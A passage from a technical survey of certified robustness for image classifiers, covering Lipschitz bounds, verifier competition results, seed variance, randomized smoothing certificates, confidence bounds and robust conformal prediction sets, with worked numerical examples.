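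A single constant for the whole input space can give a looser bound than a local one, because the network may be much flatter near x than elsewhere. But Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, there is another classifier that gives them the same labels and certifies them with a global constant. Their proof builds a function whose output grows with the distance to the boundary at the same rate everywhere, but it doesn't show that training will find such a function.

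### Sampling the Lipschitz constant

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and co-workers introduced in 2018, is designed to estimate a useful local constant for any network without special training. It samples batches of points in the ball, computes the length of the gap's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, takes the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of L, and divides the gap at x by this estimate.

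CLEVER's radius is not certified, because the calculation in the previous sections is valid only if L is an upper bound, and a sample cannot guarantee one. Suppose that the gradient in the running example has length 4 almost everywhere, but length 400 in a region that fills a millionth of the ball. A sample of 100,000 points misses this region about 90% of the time, and when it does, CLEVER returns a radius of about 0.5. If the region lies 0.1 from x, the margin could fall below zero within 0.01 of entering it. Fitting a distribution to the maxima doesn't help, because none of them came from the steep region. RoMA's normal curve can be wrong for the same reason.

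CLEVER can still be useful for comparing networks that are too large to verify. A low score suggests a steep network, and one can run an attack to check whether an adversarial example exists. But the score can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

SobolBox, an entrant in the verification competition, also relies on sampling. Its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, under the stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, the organisers marked 55 of its results as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools combined. Kaulen and colleagues ranked it last of seven tools.

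### What verifiers can handle now

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won the regular track again with 2,344.0 points, closely followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6, then PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools still combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. It returned 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, and the organisers list no incorrect results for it, compared with 94 for NeuralSAT. This doesn't establish that the tool is sound, because on benchmarks without known answers, a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check, a requirement that would matter more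 as AI writes more of the verifiers.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 2025 benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its queries perturb only one pixel. They also included two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. For the transformers, the proposers selected images on which an attack had failed and a simple linear bound had been too weak.

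A verifier's time limit can obscure which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network and a wider version of it. Widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 from 66.04% to 60.28%. The verifier also ran out of time on more images, 1,433 instead of 658. If all of these images were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the narrower one's 72.62%. The wider network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

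### The best certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to have the best deterministic results for ℓ2 perturbations. Its network uses orthogonal matrices throughout, and its optimiser keeps them orthogonal during training. The network replaces convolutions, the standard way for image networks to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because they proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. This design made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

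The table shows their results alongside the ℓ∞ results from the competition report. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | Ladner and colleagues |
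| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | Hu and colleagues |

The ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 use extra training images from a generative model. Without them, the best LipNeXt network reached a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255 and 45.9% at 108/255. An older network called AOL, also trained without extra images, reached 49.0% at 108/255, although its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

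The improvement on ImageNet is large at radius 1, where the earlier record was 14.2%. At 36/255, a network called BRONet had already reached 40.7% with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, each trained for one radius.

These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the radius allows about 0.65 levels per value. A radius of 1 allows about the same change per value in an ImageNet photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

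None of the certified accuracies guarantees a confidence above 1/K. If the vector of logits has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a gap of 0.2 is enough to certify the label at a radius of 36/255. Guaranteeing a confidence of 0.9 at the same radius with ten classes would require a gap of 4.59. An input with that gap would have a certified label radius of 3.25, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has already fallen to 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, so few images, if any, are likely to have a gap that large.

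Much of this difficulty again depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by 20 lowers the required gap, in the original units, from 4.59 to 0.42, which corresponds to a label radius of about 0.30. Many more images would then pass, although their labels and label certificates would not change.

### Differences between training seeds

Most published certified accuracies come from a single trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tests how much certified accuracy depends on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The researchers trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

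| ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified share (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation in the certified share ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius. The researchers also surveyed 11 papers, including LipNeXt, that reported improvements of 2.04 to 9.85 points in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals.

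The MNIST figures look less extreme when expressed as radii. The mean certified share falls by about 59 percentage points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a difference of 29 points corresponds to a change of only about 0.001 in radius, or roughly 14%. Some of the variation may also come from images on which the verifier timed out.

The ten networks had ordinary training that did not aim to make them certifiable, and the radii are tiny. The size of the variation may therefore differ for networks like LipNeXt, whose design controls the Lipschitz constant. An eight-point gain on ImageNet could easily be real, but a half-point lead over BRONet is too small to rank the two designs without repeated training runs.

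The researchers also checked whether a seed that gave a high certified share on some images would do so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' certified shares on each. For MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, so the differences between the networks are not an accident of the chosen images. For the Mars images it fell as low as 31.1%. The Mars networks differed less to begin with, so with only ten networks and 50 images in each half, chance could account for much of that drop.

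In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the radius at which all but a chosen fraction of correctly classified inputs, such as 5%, are still robust. Their "margin" is a distance in input space, not a difference between scores. Reporting this radius would make results less sensitive to the choice of test radius than reporting the share of inputs robust at a fixed radius, when that share falls steeply as the radius grows. The method requires finding the largest robust radius for each input, which usually takes several verifier queries. In their experiments, about 100 inputs were enough to identify the more robust of two networks if they assumed that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, and about 200 without that assumption.

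## Certificates obtained by averaging over random noise

Verifiers and Lipschitz bounds analyse a network's internals, so they work best on small networks or ones designed for certification. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and its certified radius depends only on the noise scale and the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the radius formula that most later work uses. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. gave smaller radii.

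### From votes to a radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of x the winning label c. If the base classifier also predicts c at x itself, p is the share of neighbours that keep the label. When the noise is Gaussian with scale σ and p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns c at every input closer to x than the ℓ2 distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.06, a share of 0.9 gives 0.32 and a share of 0.99 gives 0.58.

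This version treats all the other votes as votes for a single class. If q is the largest share of any other class, the general radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The difference can matter when there are many classes. For example, if a label gets 45% of the votes and no other gets more than 5%, it has a radius of 0.19 under the general formula and none under the simple one.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

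1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. (Reusing the first 100 would favour labels that won by luck.)
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that holds at a statistical confidence level of 1 − α, with α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula and return the label and radius. Otherwise abstain.

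The base classifier has to label noisy images well, so it was trained on images with the same noise. The table gives the results on a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best noise scale for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 67 | 57 | 57 | 44 |
| Noise scale σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

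Even these 2019 results are well above LipNeXt's deterministic 22.4% at radius 1. However, the guarantee can fail with a small probability and requires far more computation. More noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the vote may change. From the vote at x, we know that the base classifier gives label c to a share p of the original cloud, but not where those points lie. The proof is therefore based on the worst case, the arrangement in which c loses the most votes when the cloud moves.

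Moving the cloud by δ makes points ahead of x in that direction more likely and points behind it less likely. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of a point's new likelihood to its old one depends only on how far the point lies along δ. The worst base classifier assigns c to the points with the lowest ratios until they make up a share p of the original cloud. Swapping any of them for outside points with the same share of the original cloud could only give c more votes after the move. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

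The points with the lowest ratios fill a half-space, the region behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share p of the original cloud, the half-space has to extend σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. A move of length d brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by d, so the share that remains is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as d is below the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). The radius is the same in every direction because the calculation doesn't depend on the direction of δ.

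Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at the perturbed input. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information than the vote shares at x.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and may be false for the base classifier. Take a classifier with a certified radius of 0.5 and change its label inside a tiny ball, of radius 0.001, that lies 0.01 from x. The base classifier now has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.01. But for an input with thousands of entries, practically no noisy copies land in the tiny ball, so the vote and the radius stay the same. *Position* (2025) describes the certified object as the model "re-construed as a *smoothed classifier*". A developer who computes certificates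 by smoothing and then deploys the base classifier has no guarantee about the deployed system. (Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because smoothing never changes their labels.)

The deployed smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction, but it needs fewer copies than certification does. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is almost tied. The true winner stays the same within the certified radius, but the deployed system may abstain on that input most of the time.

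### The ceiling set by sampling

A finite sample never proves that p is 1. After n unanimous votes, the best lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the procedure can return is

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label cannot exceed this radius, so plots of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero there. More votes raise the maximum very little. A radius of 4σ, which is 1 here, requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires 24 million.

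Sampling error matters less for inputs close to the boundary. In the running example, the true share of 0.977 corresponds to a radius of 0.5. A typical sample certifies a radius of about 0.43 with 1,000 votes, 0.48 with 10,000 and 0.49 with 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for this reduction in radius, which lets a user choose the number of votes in advance.

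Hu and colleagues object that each certificate can be false with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering this probability would require many more samples. The second objection seems overstated. The ceiling depends on ln(α)/n, where α is the allowed failure probability and n is the number of samples, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples to keep the same ceiling. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the ceiling falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

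Their objection to the computing time is harder to answer. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Certifying the average score

In standard randomized smoothing, each noisy copy of the input counts as one vote, whether the base classifier gives the winning label a score of 0.51 or 0.99. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) average the scores instead. The smoothed classifier's confidence at x is then the mean neighbourhood confidence C(x), and they certify that it stays above a threshold η throughout a ball around x.

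Their simpler certificate uses only the mean. The half-space argument still works, with a worst-case classifier that scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. At distance d from x, the mean confidence is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(C(x)) − d/σ),

so it stays above η up to a radius of σ · (Φ⁻¹(C(x)) − Φ⁻¹(η)). With a plus sign in front of d/σ, the same expression gives an upper bound. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹(C) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The constant comes entirely from the noise, so any base classifier has it, however steep its own scores are.

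A certificate based only on the mean score can greatly understate the true radius. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the top class a score of 0.55 at every noisy copy of the input. Moving the input cannot change the mean, so the true radius is unlimited. But the certificate must also hold for a classifier with the same mean that scores 1 on 55% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. With σ = 0.25, that classifier's mean could fall to 0.5 at a radius of only 0.03.

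Their stronger certificate uses the whole distribution of scores. It sets thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n and estimates the share q_j of noisy copies that score at least s_j. Each share is a vote of its own, on whether the score reaches s_j, so each obeys the half-space bound. Adding up the steps gives

C(x′) ≥ Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_j) − d/σ), with s₀ = 0.

In the worst case for this bound, the score descends like a staircase in the direction of the attack.

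For example, suppose half of the copies score 0.9 and the other half 0.6, so the mean is 0.75. After a move of half a σ, the mean-only bound is 0.57. The distribution bound keeps the first 0.6, because all the copies score at least that much. The share that scores 0.9 could fall from 0.5 to 0.31 at worst, so the new mean is at least 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.69. As the move grows, the mean-only bound approaches 0, but the distribution bound never falls below 0.6.

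Kumar and colleagues compared the mean-only bound with the distribution bound on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. On both datasets, the distribution bound certified clearly more images at the same threshold and radius, for example at 0.25. They then gave the mean-only bound an advantage on CIFAR-10 by using the sample average with no allowance for error. It still did worse in most cases, so the difference comes mainly from the shape of the distribution rather than from a cruder estimate of the mean.

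They also applied both bounds to the average confidence-score margin. If that average is positive, the class has the highest mean score. Requiring a positive margin certified slightly more images than requiring a mean score above 0.5, probably because a class can have the highest score with less than half of the total when there are many classes.

A certified mean of 0.8 does not determine the base classifier's score at any single point, which could be 0.3. Kumar and colleagues also state that their method does not guarantee calibration.

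### Three certificates for the running example

The running example has a logit margin of 2 at x, a gradient of length 4 and noise with σ = 0.25. The share of noisy copies that keep the label is Φ(2), and the mean score is 0.844. The table gives the radius within which each method certifies the smoothed label, both for this example and for the classifier that scores 0.55 everywhere. The methods that use the mean or the distribution of scores have a threshold of η = 0.5. The sampled figures assume α = 0.001 and a sample that matches the true distribution.

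| Information used | Running example, exact | Running example, 100,000 samples | 0.55 everywhere, exact | 0.55 everywhere, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.50 | 0.49 | unlimited | 0.95 |
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Distribution of scores | 0.50 | 0.41 | unlimited | 0.29 |

Without sampling error, the votes and the distribution both give the true distance to the boundary, while the mean alone gives about half of it.

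The distribution bound is exact here because the linear classifier is the worst case. Its score falls steadily in one direction and stays constant in all the others. An attack of length d directly against the gradient lowers the logit margin of every point in the cloud by 4d, and the mean score equals the distribution bound at every d. At d = 0.5, the margins are symmetric around zero, so the mean score is 0.5.

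This also holds for stricter thresholds. The mean score stays above 0.8 up to a distance of 0.087. The distribution bound certifies that full distance, while the mean-only bound certifies 0.043. The base classifier's score stays above 0.8 farther out, up to 0.153, because averaging over the noise lowers the score at x from 0.881 to 0.844.

Sampling error weakens the distribution bound more than the others. Kumar and colleagues use an inequality that allows the same error, 0.6 percentage points here, in the share above every threshold. The bound must therefore allow for 0.6% of the noisy copies scoring 0. After the input moves by 0.4, such copies could make up 18% of the total. Certificates based on votes avoid most of this loss because the binomial bound is much tighter when almost all the votes agree.

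Of the three exact radii, only the mean-only radius depends on the scale of the logits. Tripling the logits raises it from 0.25 to 0.43, because the mean score moves closer to the share of votes. The other two radii stay at 0.5.

### Prediction sets and calibration under attack

Penso's thesis builds its sets of candidate labels with conformal prediction. To cover the true label 90% of the time, the user records the true label's score on each held-out example and finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores reach. The set for a new input contains every label whose score reaches the cutoff. An attacker can push the true label's score below the cutoff. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and co-workers showed that ordinary sets lose their coverage this way and proposed smoothing as a remedy.

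The remedy is to compute an upper bound on each label's smoothed score over all inputs within distance r of the observed input, and to include the label if this bound reaches the cutoff. If the attacker moved the input by at most r, the original input is within that distance, so the new set contains every label in the original set and the 90% guarantee still holds. Looser bounds admit more labels, and the set becomes useless if it includes all of them.

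Gendler and colleagues used the mean-only bound. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, instead use the distribution bound of Kumar and colleagues. Suppose a wrong label scores 0.2 on every noisy copy and the cutoff is 0.3. At a radius of 0.5σ, the label enters the prediction set under the mean-only upper bound, which is 0.37, but not under the distribution bound, which is 0.2.

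In experiments on photographs and a graph dataset, the distribution bound gave smaller sets at every radius, and its advantage grew with the radius. The original method also did not account for sampling error. When it was corrected for this error, its CIFAR-10 sets grew to include nearly all ten classes at large radii, while the new sets stayed small.

They also protected against an attacker who alters the held-out examples. When the attacker could move each example by up to 0.12, the sets contained 3.17 labels on average. When the limit was 0.25, they contained 7.32 of the ten labels on average, too many to be of much practical use.

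Bounds on scores can also limit how much an attacker can damage calibration. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an ImageNet network from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any predicted labels, so a label certificate gives no protection against this kind of attack.

Emde and colleagues' defence combines label certificates with the score bounds of Kumar and colleagues. They apply it first to the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the top score and 1 if the predicted label is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Because the predicted labels cannot change, the worst attack lowers the score of every correct prediction and raises that of every wrong one as far as the bounds allow. For example, if a correct prediction's score could fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and a wrong one's could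 rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the Brier score for the pair could rise from 0.185 to 0.365. The maximum expected calibration error is harder to compute because scores can move between bins, so they only approximate it.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Because the vote formula is tight, certifying a larger radius requires extra information or a better base classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues) also used the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which improved ℓ2 radii slightly and ℓ1 radii more. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) averaged the logits of 3 to 10 networks. The averaged logits varied less under noise, which raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single network.

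*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds the base classifier's Lipschitz continuity to the calculation. The worst case in the half-space argument jumps from one class to another at the boundary, and a classifier whose scores change slowly cannot do that. However, the method requires a bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it no longer works for an arbitrary black box.

A single noise scale is also a compromise, since inputs near the boundary need little noise and those far from it could tolerate more. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows why varying the scale is hard. In high dimensions, almost all noise vectors drawn at one scale have nearly the same length, so a base classifier could distinguish two scales by length alone and return different classes for each. The paper proves that if a neighbour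 of a CIFAR-10 image, however close, gets 5% less noise than the image itself, no certificate can cover that neighbour unless the winning share at the image exceeds 99.96%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise scale can vary between inputs as long as it stays constant within each certified region, which removes the need for a single scale for all inputs. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise scale achieved, with a modest increase in computation. This looks like the most useful recent improvement in certified radius because it still makes no assumptions about the base classifier.

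Other work reduces the number of samples. Horváth and colleagues had already cut it by a factor of up to 55 for users who fix the radius in advance. At σ = 0.25, 40 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.25, so an easy input doesn't need most of the usual 100,000 samples. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates the average score margin using confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid while a user keeps checking them. In the running example, though, better estimates cannot raise the mean-only certificate above a radius of 0.25, because that is what the exact mean gives.

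*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) builds on the Laplace bridge, a formula that approximates the distribution of confidence scores when the logits are normally distributed. RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces computationally intensive certificates with proxies that need less computation.

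Conformal guarantees of this kind hold on average over inputs that resemble the calibration data, whereas Cohen and colleagues bound the chance of error separately for each input. This matters for security because an attacker can choose inputs that don't resemble the calibration data.

Prediction sets allow the largest reduction in the number of noisy samples. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a method that needs only one noisy copy per input and still produces smaller sets on average than methods that use about 100. The method certifies the coverage of the whole procedure rather than the score of each label. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, so the half-space bound applies to it. For a radius of 0.5σ, calibrating the sets to 96.3% coverage on clean inputs guarantees at least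 90% coverage under attack.

Guarantees about calibration have advanced less. *CalCErt* (2026) bounds the calibration error of medical image classifiers within each bin of confidence scores. It uses a first-order approximation around each image to estimate how far the scores can move. If the scores change faster elsewhere in the ball, the true change can exceed the estimate, so the result is weaker than a strict certificate. The score bounds of Kumar and colleagues don't have this weakness but apply only to smoothed classifiers.

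## Whether confidence at an input predicts robustness around it

The measures so far all require checking the region around the input, either by running a verifier or by evaluating up to 100,000 noisy copies. The confidence score at the input itself needs no extra computation. If a high score reliably indicated robustness around the input, a user could set a threshold on the score and skip those checks.

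In a two-class model, an input's score determines its logit margin but not how quickly that margin falls with distance, so the score can predict the radius only if this slope is similar from input to input, or at least bounded. In the running example, the score is 0.881, the margin falls by 4 per unit of distance, and the boundary is 0.5 away. If the margin at another two-class input with the same score fell by 40 per unit of distance, the boundary would be only 0.05 away.

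With a Lipschitz constant L for the logit gaps, the link becomes a guarantee. An input with a score p above 0.5 keeps its label at every distance below

ln(p / (1 − p)) / L.

This holds for any number of classes, because the runner-up can score at most 1 − p. With L = 4, a score of 0.6 guarantees a radius of 0.10 and a score of 0.99 guarantees 1.15. Ordinary networks rarely have a useful bound, so whether confidence predicts their robustness has to be tested empirically.

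### Where the score misleads

Before developing their certificate for the average score, Kumar and colleagues plotted each image's softmax score against its certified radius from randomized smoothing. They used Cohen and colleagues' networks with σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, while many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii.

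The ImageNet result is partly due to how the score and the radius are calculated. With 1,000 classes, a class that leads each of the others by a logit margin of 5 wins clearly but scores only 0.13. The sampling ceiling of about 0.95 also gives many ImageNet images the same radius, which hides any differences between them. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying, because a user who trusts a high score there may get very little robustness.

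A smoothing radius is calculated from the share of noisy copies that keep the label, so these plots also suggest that the score is a poor guide to that share. Han and colleagues tested this more directly by using the softmax score to estimate average-case robustness. The score is a reasonable candidate because it differs from their softmax-like shortcut for estimating the share only in that the shortcut divides each logit margin by σ times the length of its gradient. They prove that the two can match in a linear case where the margins' gradients all have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

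On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the score was less accurate than any of the analytical estimators it was compared with. One reason is that the score doesn't depend on the noise. In the running example it is 0.881 at every σ, while the share falls from 0.977 at σ = 0.25 to 0.841 at 0.5 and 0.691 at 1. The score was close to the share at small σ, but only because this network gave most images a high score and nearly all their neighbours kept the label. The score could still rank inputs in the right order, but this comparison doesn't test that.

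Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a score at a single point places no limit on how the classifier behaves nearby. For any margin A and slope n, however large, they construct a two-class linear classifier, like the running example, with margin A at x and slope n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the score at x is 0.99995, but the boundary is 0.01 away.

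The theorem concerns only the slope, and a steep slope alone doesn't make an input fragile, because scaling up the logits steepens the slope without moving the decision boundary. Fragility depends on the ratio A/n, which the construction can make arbitrarily small. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them.

Their experiments give some indirect evidence about trained networks. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so they attacked only 20% of the images in each training batch and compared ways of choosing them. One method ranks images by logit margin. Theirs uses a stability score, which is the change in the logits between an image and an altered version, divided by the distance between the two. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in percent.

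| Images chosen by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91.82 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Logit margin | 91.60 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| Stability score | 93.52 | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

Choosing by margin beat random choice on only one of the four datasets. The stability score did better on all four, and on CIFAR-10 it beat attacking every image, which gave 36.09%. This suggests that testing the model away from the input adds information that the margin lacks. However, the altered versions come from flips, crops and erased patches, which move an image much farther than the attack's limit of 8/255 per entry. The stability score therefore measures sensitivity to large changes, and it isn't clear why this helps against small ones.

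### Confident errors after adversarial training

Adversarial training penalises a network for its worst behaviour near each training image. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, show that success at this makes confident errors rare. For each input, take the highest loss anywhere in its ε-ball, where the loss is −ln of the true class's score. Let W be the average of these worst losses over the data. Then the probability that a random input has a neighbour with a score of at least p for a wrong class is at most

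W / (−ln(1 − p)).

If a wrong class scores at least p at some neighbour of an input, the true class scores at most 1 − p there, so the worst loss for that input is at least −ln(1 − p). By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with such a neighbour is therefore at most the average worst loss divided by −ln(1 − p).

For W = 0.5, the bound is 0.72 at p = 0.5, 0.22 at p = 0.9 and 0.11 at p = 0.99. Even moderately successful training therefore limits highly confident errors, but errors with scores just above 0.5 could occur near most inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that the bound for errors of any confidence, W/ln 2, cannot be improved without further assumptions. With a squared loss, the bound is instead W/p², which never falls below W, however confident the error is.

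The bound applies to the score at the neighbour, which is the score a user sees if an attacker has already altered the input. It doesn't give the probability that a particular confident prediction is wrong. A developer also can't simply plug in the training loss, because the bound requires the true worst loss and the attack used in training may not find it.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and co-workers had trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. Within that radius around each of 300 test images, they searched for errors with a score of at least 0.9. They found such errors around 26 of the images for this network and around 277 for an ordinarily trained network.

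They then tested the score as a filter that rejects any input scoring below a threshold. For each of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, they searched nearby for the most confident error. The table gives the percentage of images for which this attack found an error that the filter accepted.

| ℓ∞ radius | No rejection | Reject below 0.9 | Reject below 0.95 | Reject below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
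| 0.010 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.020 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.030 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

At a radius of 0.01 the filter works well, though a threshold of 0.99 also rejects about a quarter of the unaltered images. At 0.03 it helps little. For the ordinary network it has almost no effect even at 0.01, where the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images without the filter and on 98.9% with a threshold of 0.99.

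The last row of the table also undermines the first experiment, from which Wu and colleagues concluded with 90% statistical confidence that at most 18.7% of images have a confident error nearby. That conclusion assumes that no confident error exists where the attack fails to find one. At the same radius and threshold, the first attack found a nearby confident error for 8.7% of images and the second for 29.7%. The second sample contained only correctly classified images, which should have made errors harder to find, so the first attack must have missed many.

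They offer two explanations for the failure at 0.03. The attack used in training may search only a small part of such a large ball, leaving the rest uncontrolled. The ball also contains images close to random noise, and it may be unreasonable to expect confident, correct labels for them. They suggest training for robustness within about 0.01 and for low confidence farther out.

The score can also guide a search for a better label. Wu and colleagues moved each attacked input to the most confident point they could find within a small radius and used the label there. With a radius of 0.01 for both the attack and the search, 352 of 9,000 attacked inputs had the wrong label before the search. The search corrected 94 of these but made 27 correct labels wrong, leaving 285 errors. In most of those, the true label belonged to the second most confident point the search found.

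### Guarantees for every confident input

The bound of Wu and colleagues permits exceptions. Under a stricter guarantee, every possible input that scores above η keeps its label throughout its ε-ball. This guarantee avoids Ren and colleagues' objection to requiring label robustness everywhere, because inputs near the boundary can have low scores.

To prove this guarantee, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) joins two copies of the network and gives each its own input. The verifier Marabou then searches for two inputs within ε of each other that get different labels, with confidence above η on the first. If Marabou proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee holds.

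Marabou cannot handle the softmax, so they approximate it. A class's score depends on its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentials. They replace this logarithm with the largest of the other logits, which is too low by at most ln(K − 1), and replace the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments. The error in the score is at most

(K − 2) / (√(K − 1) + 1)² + 0.01.

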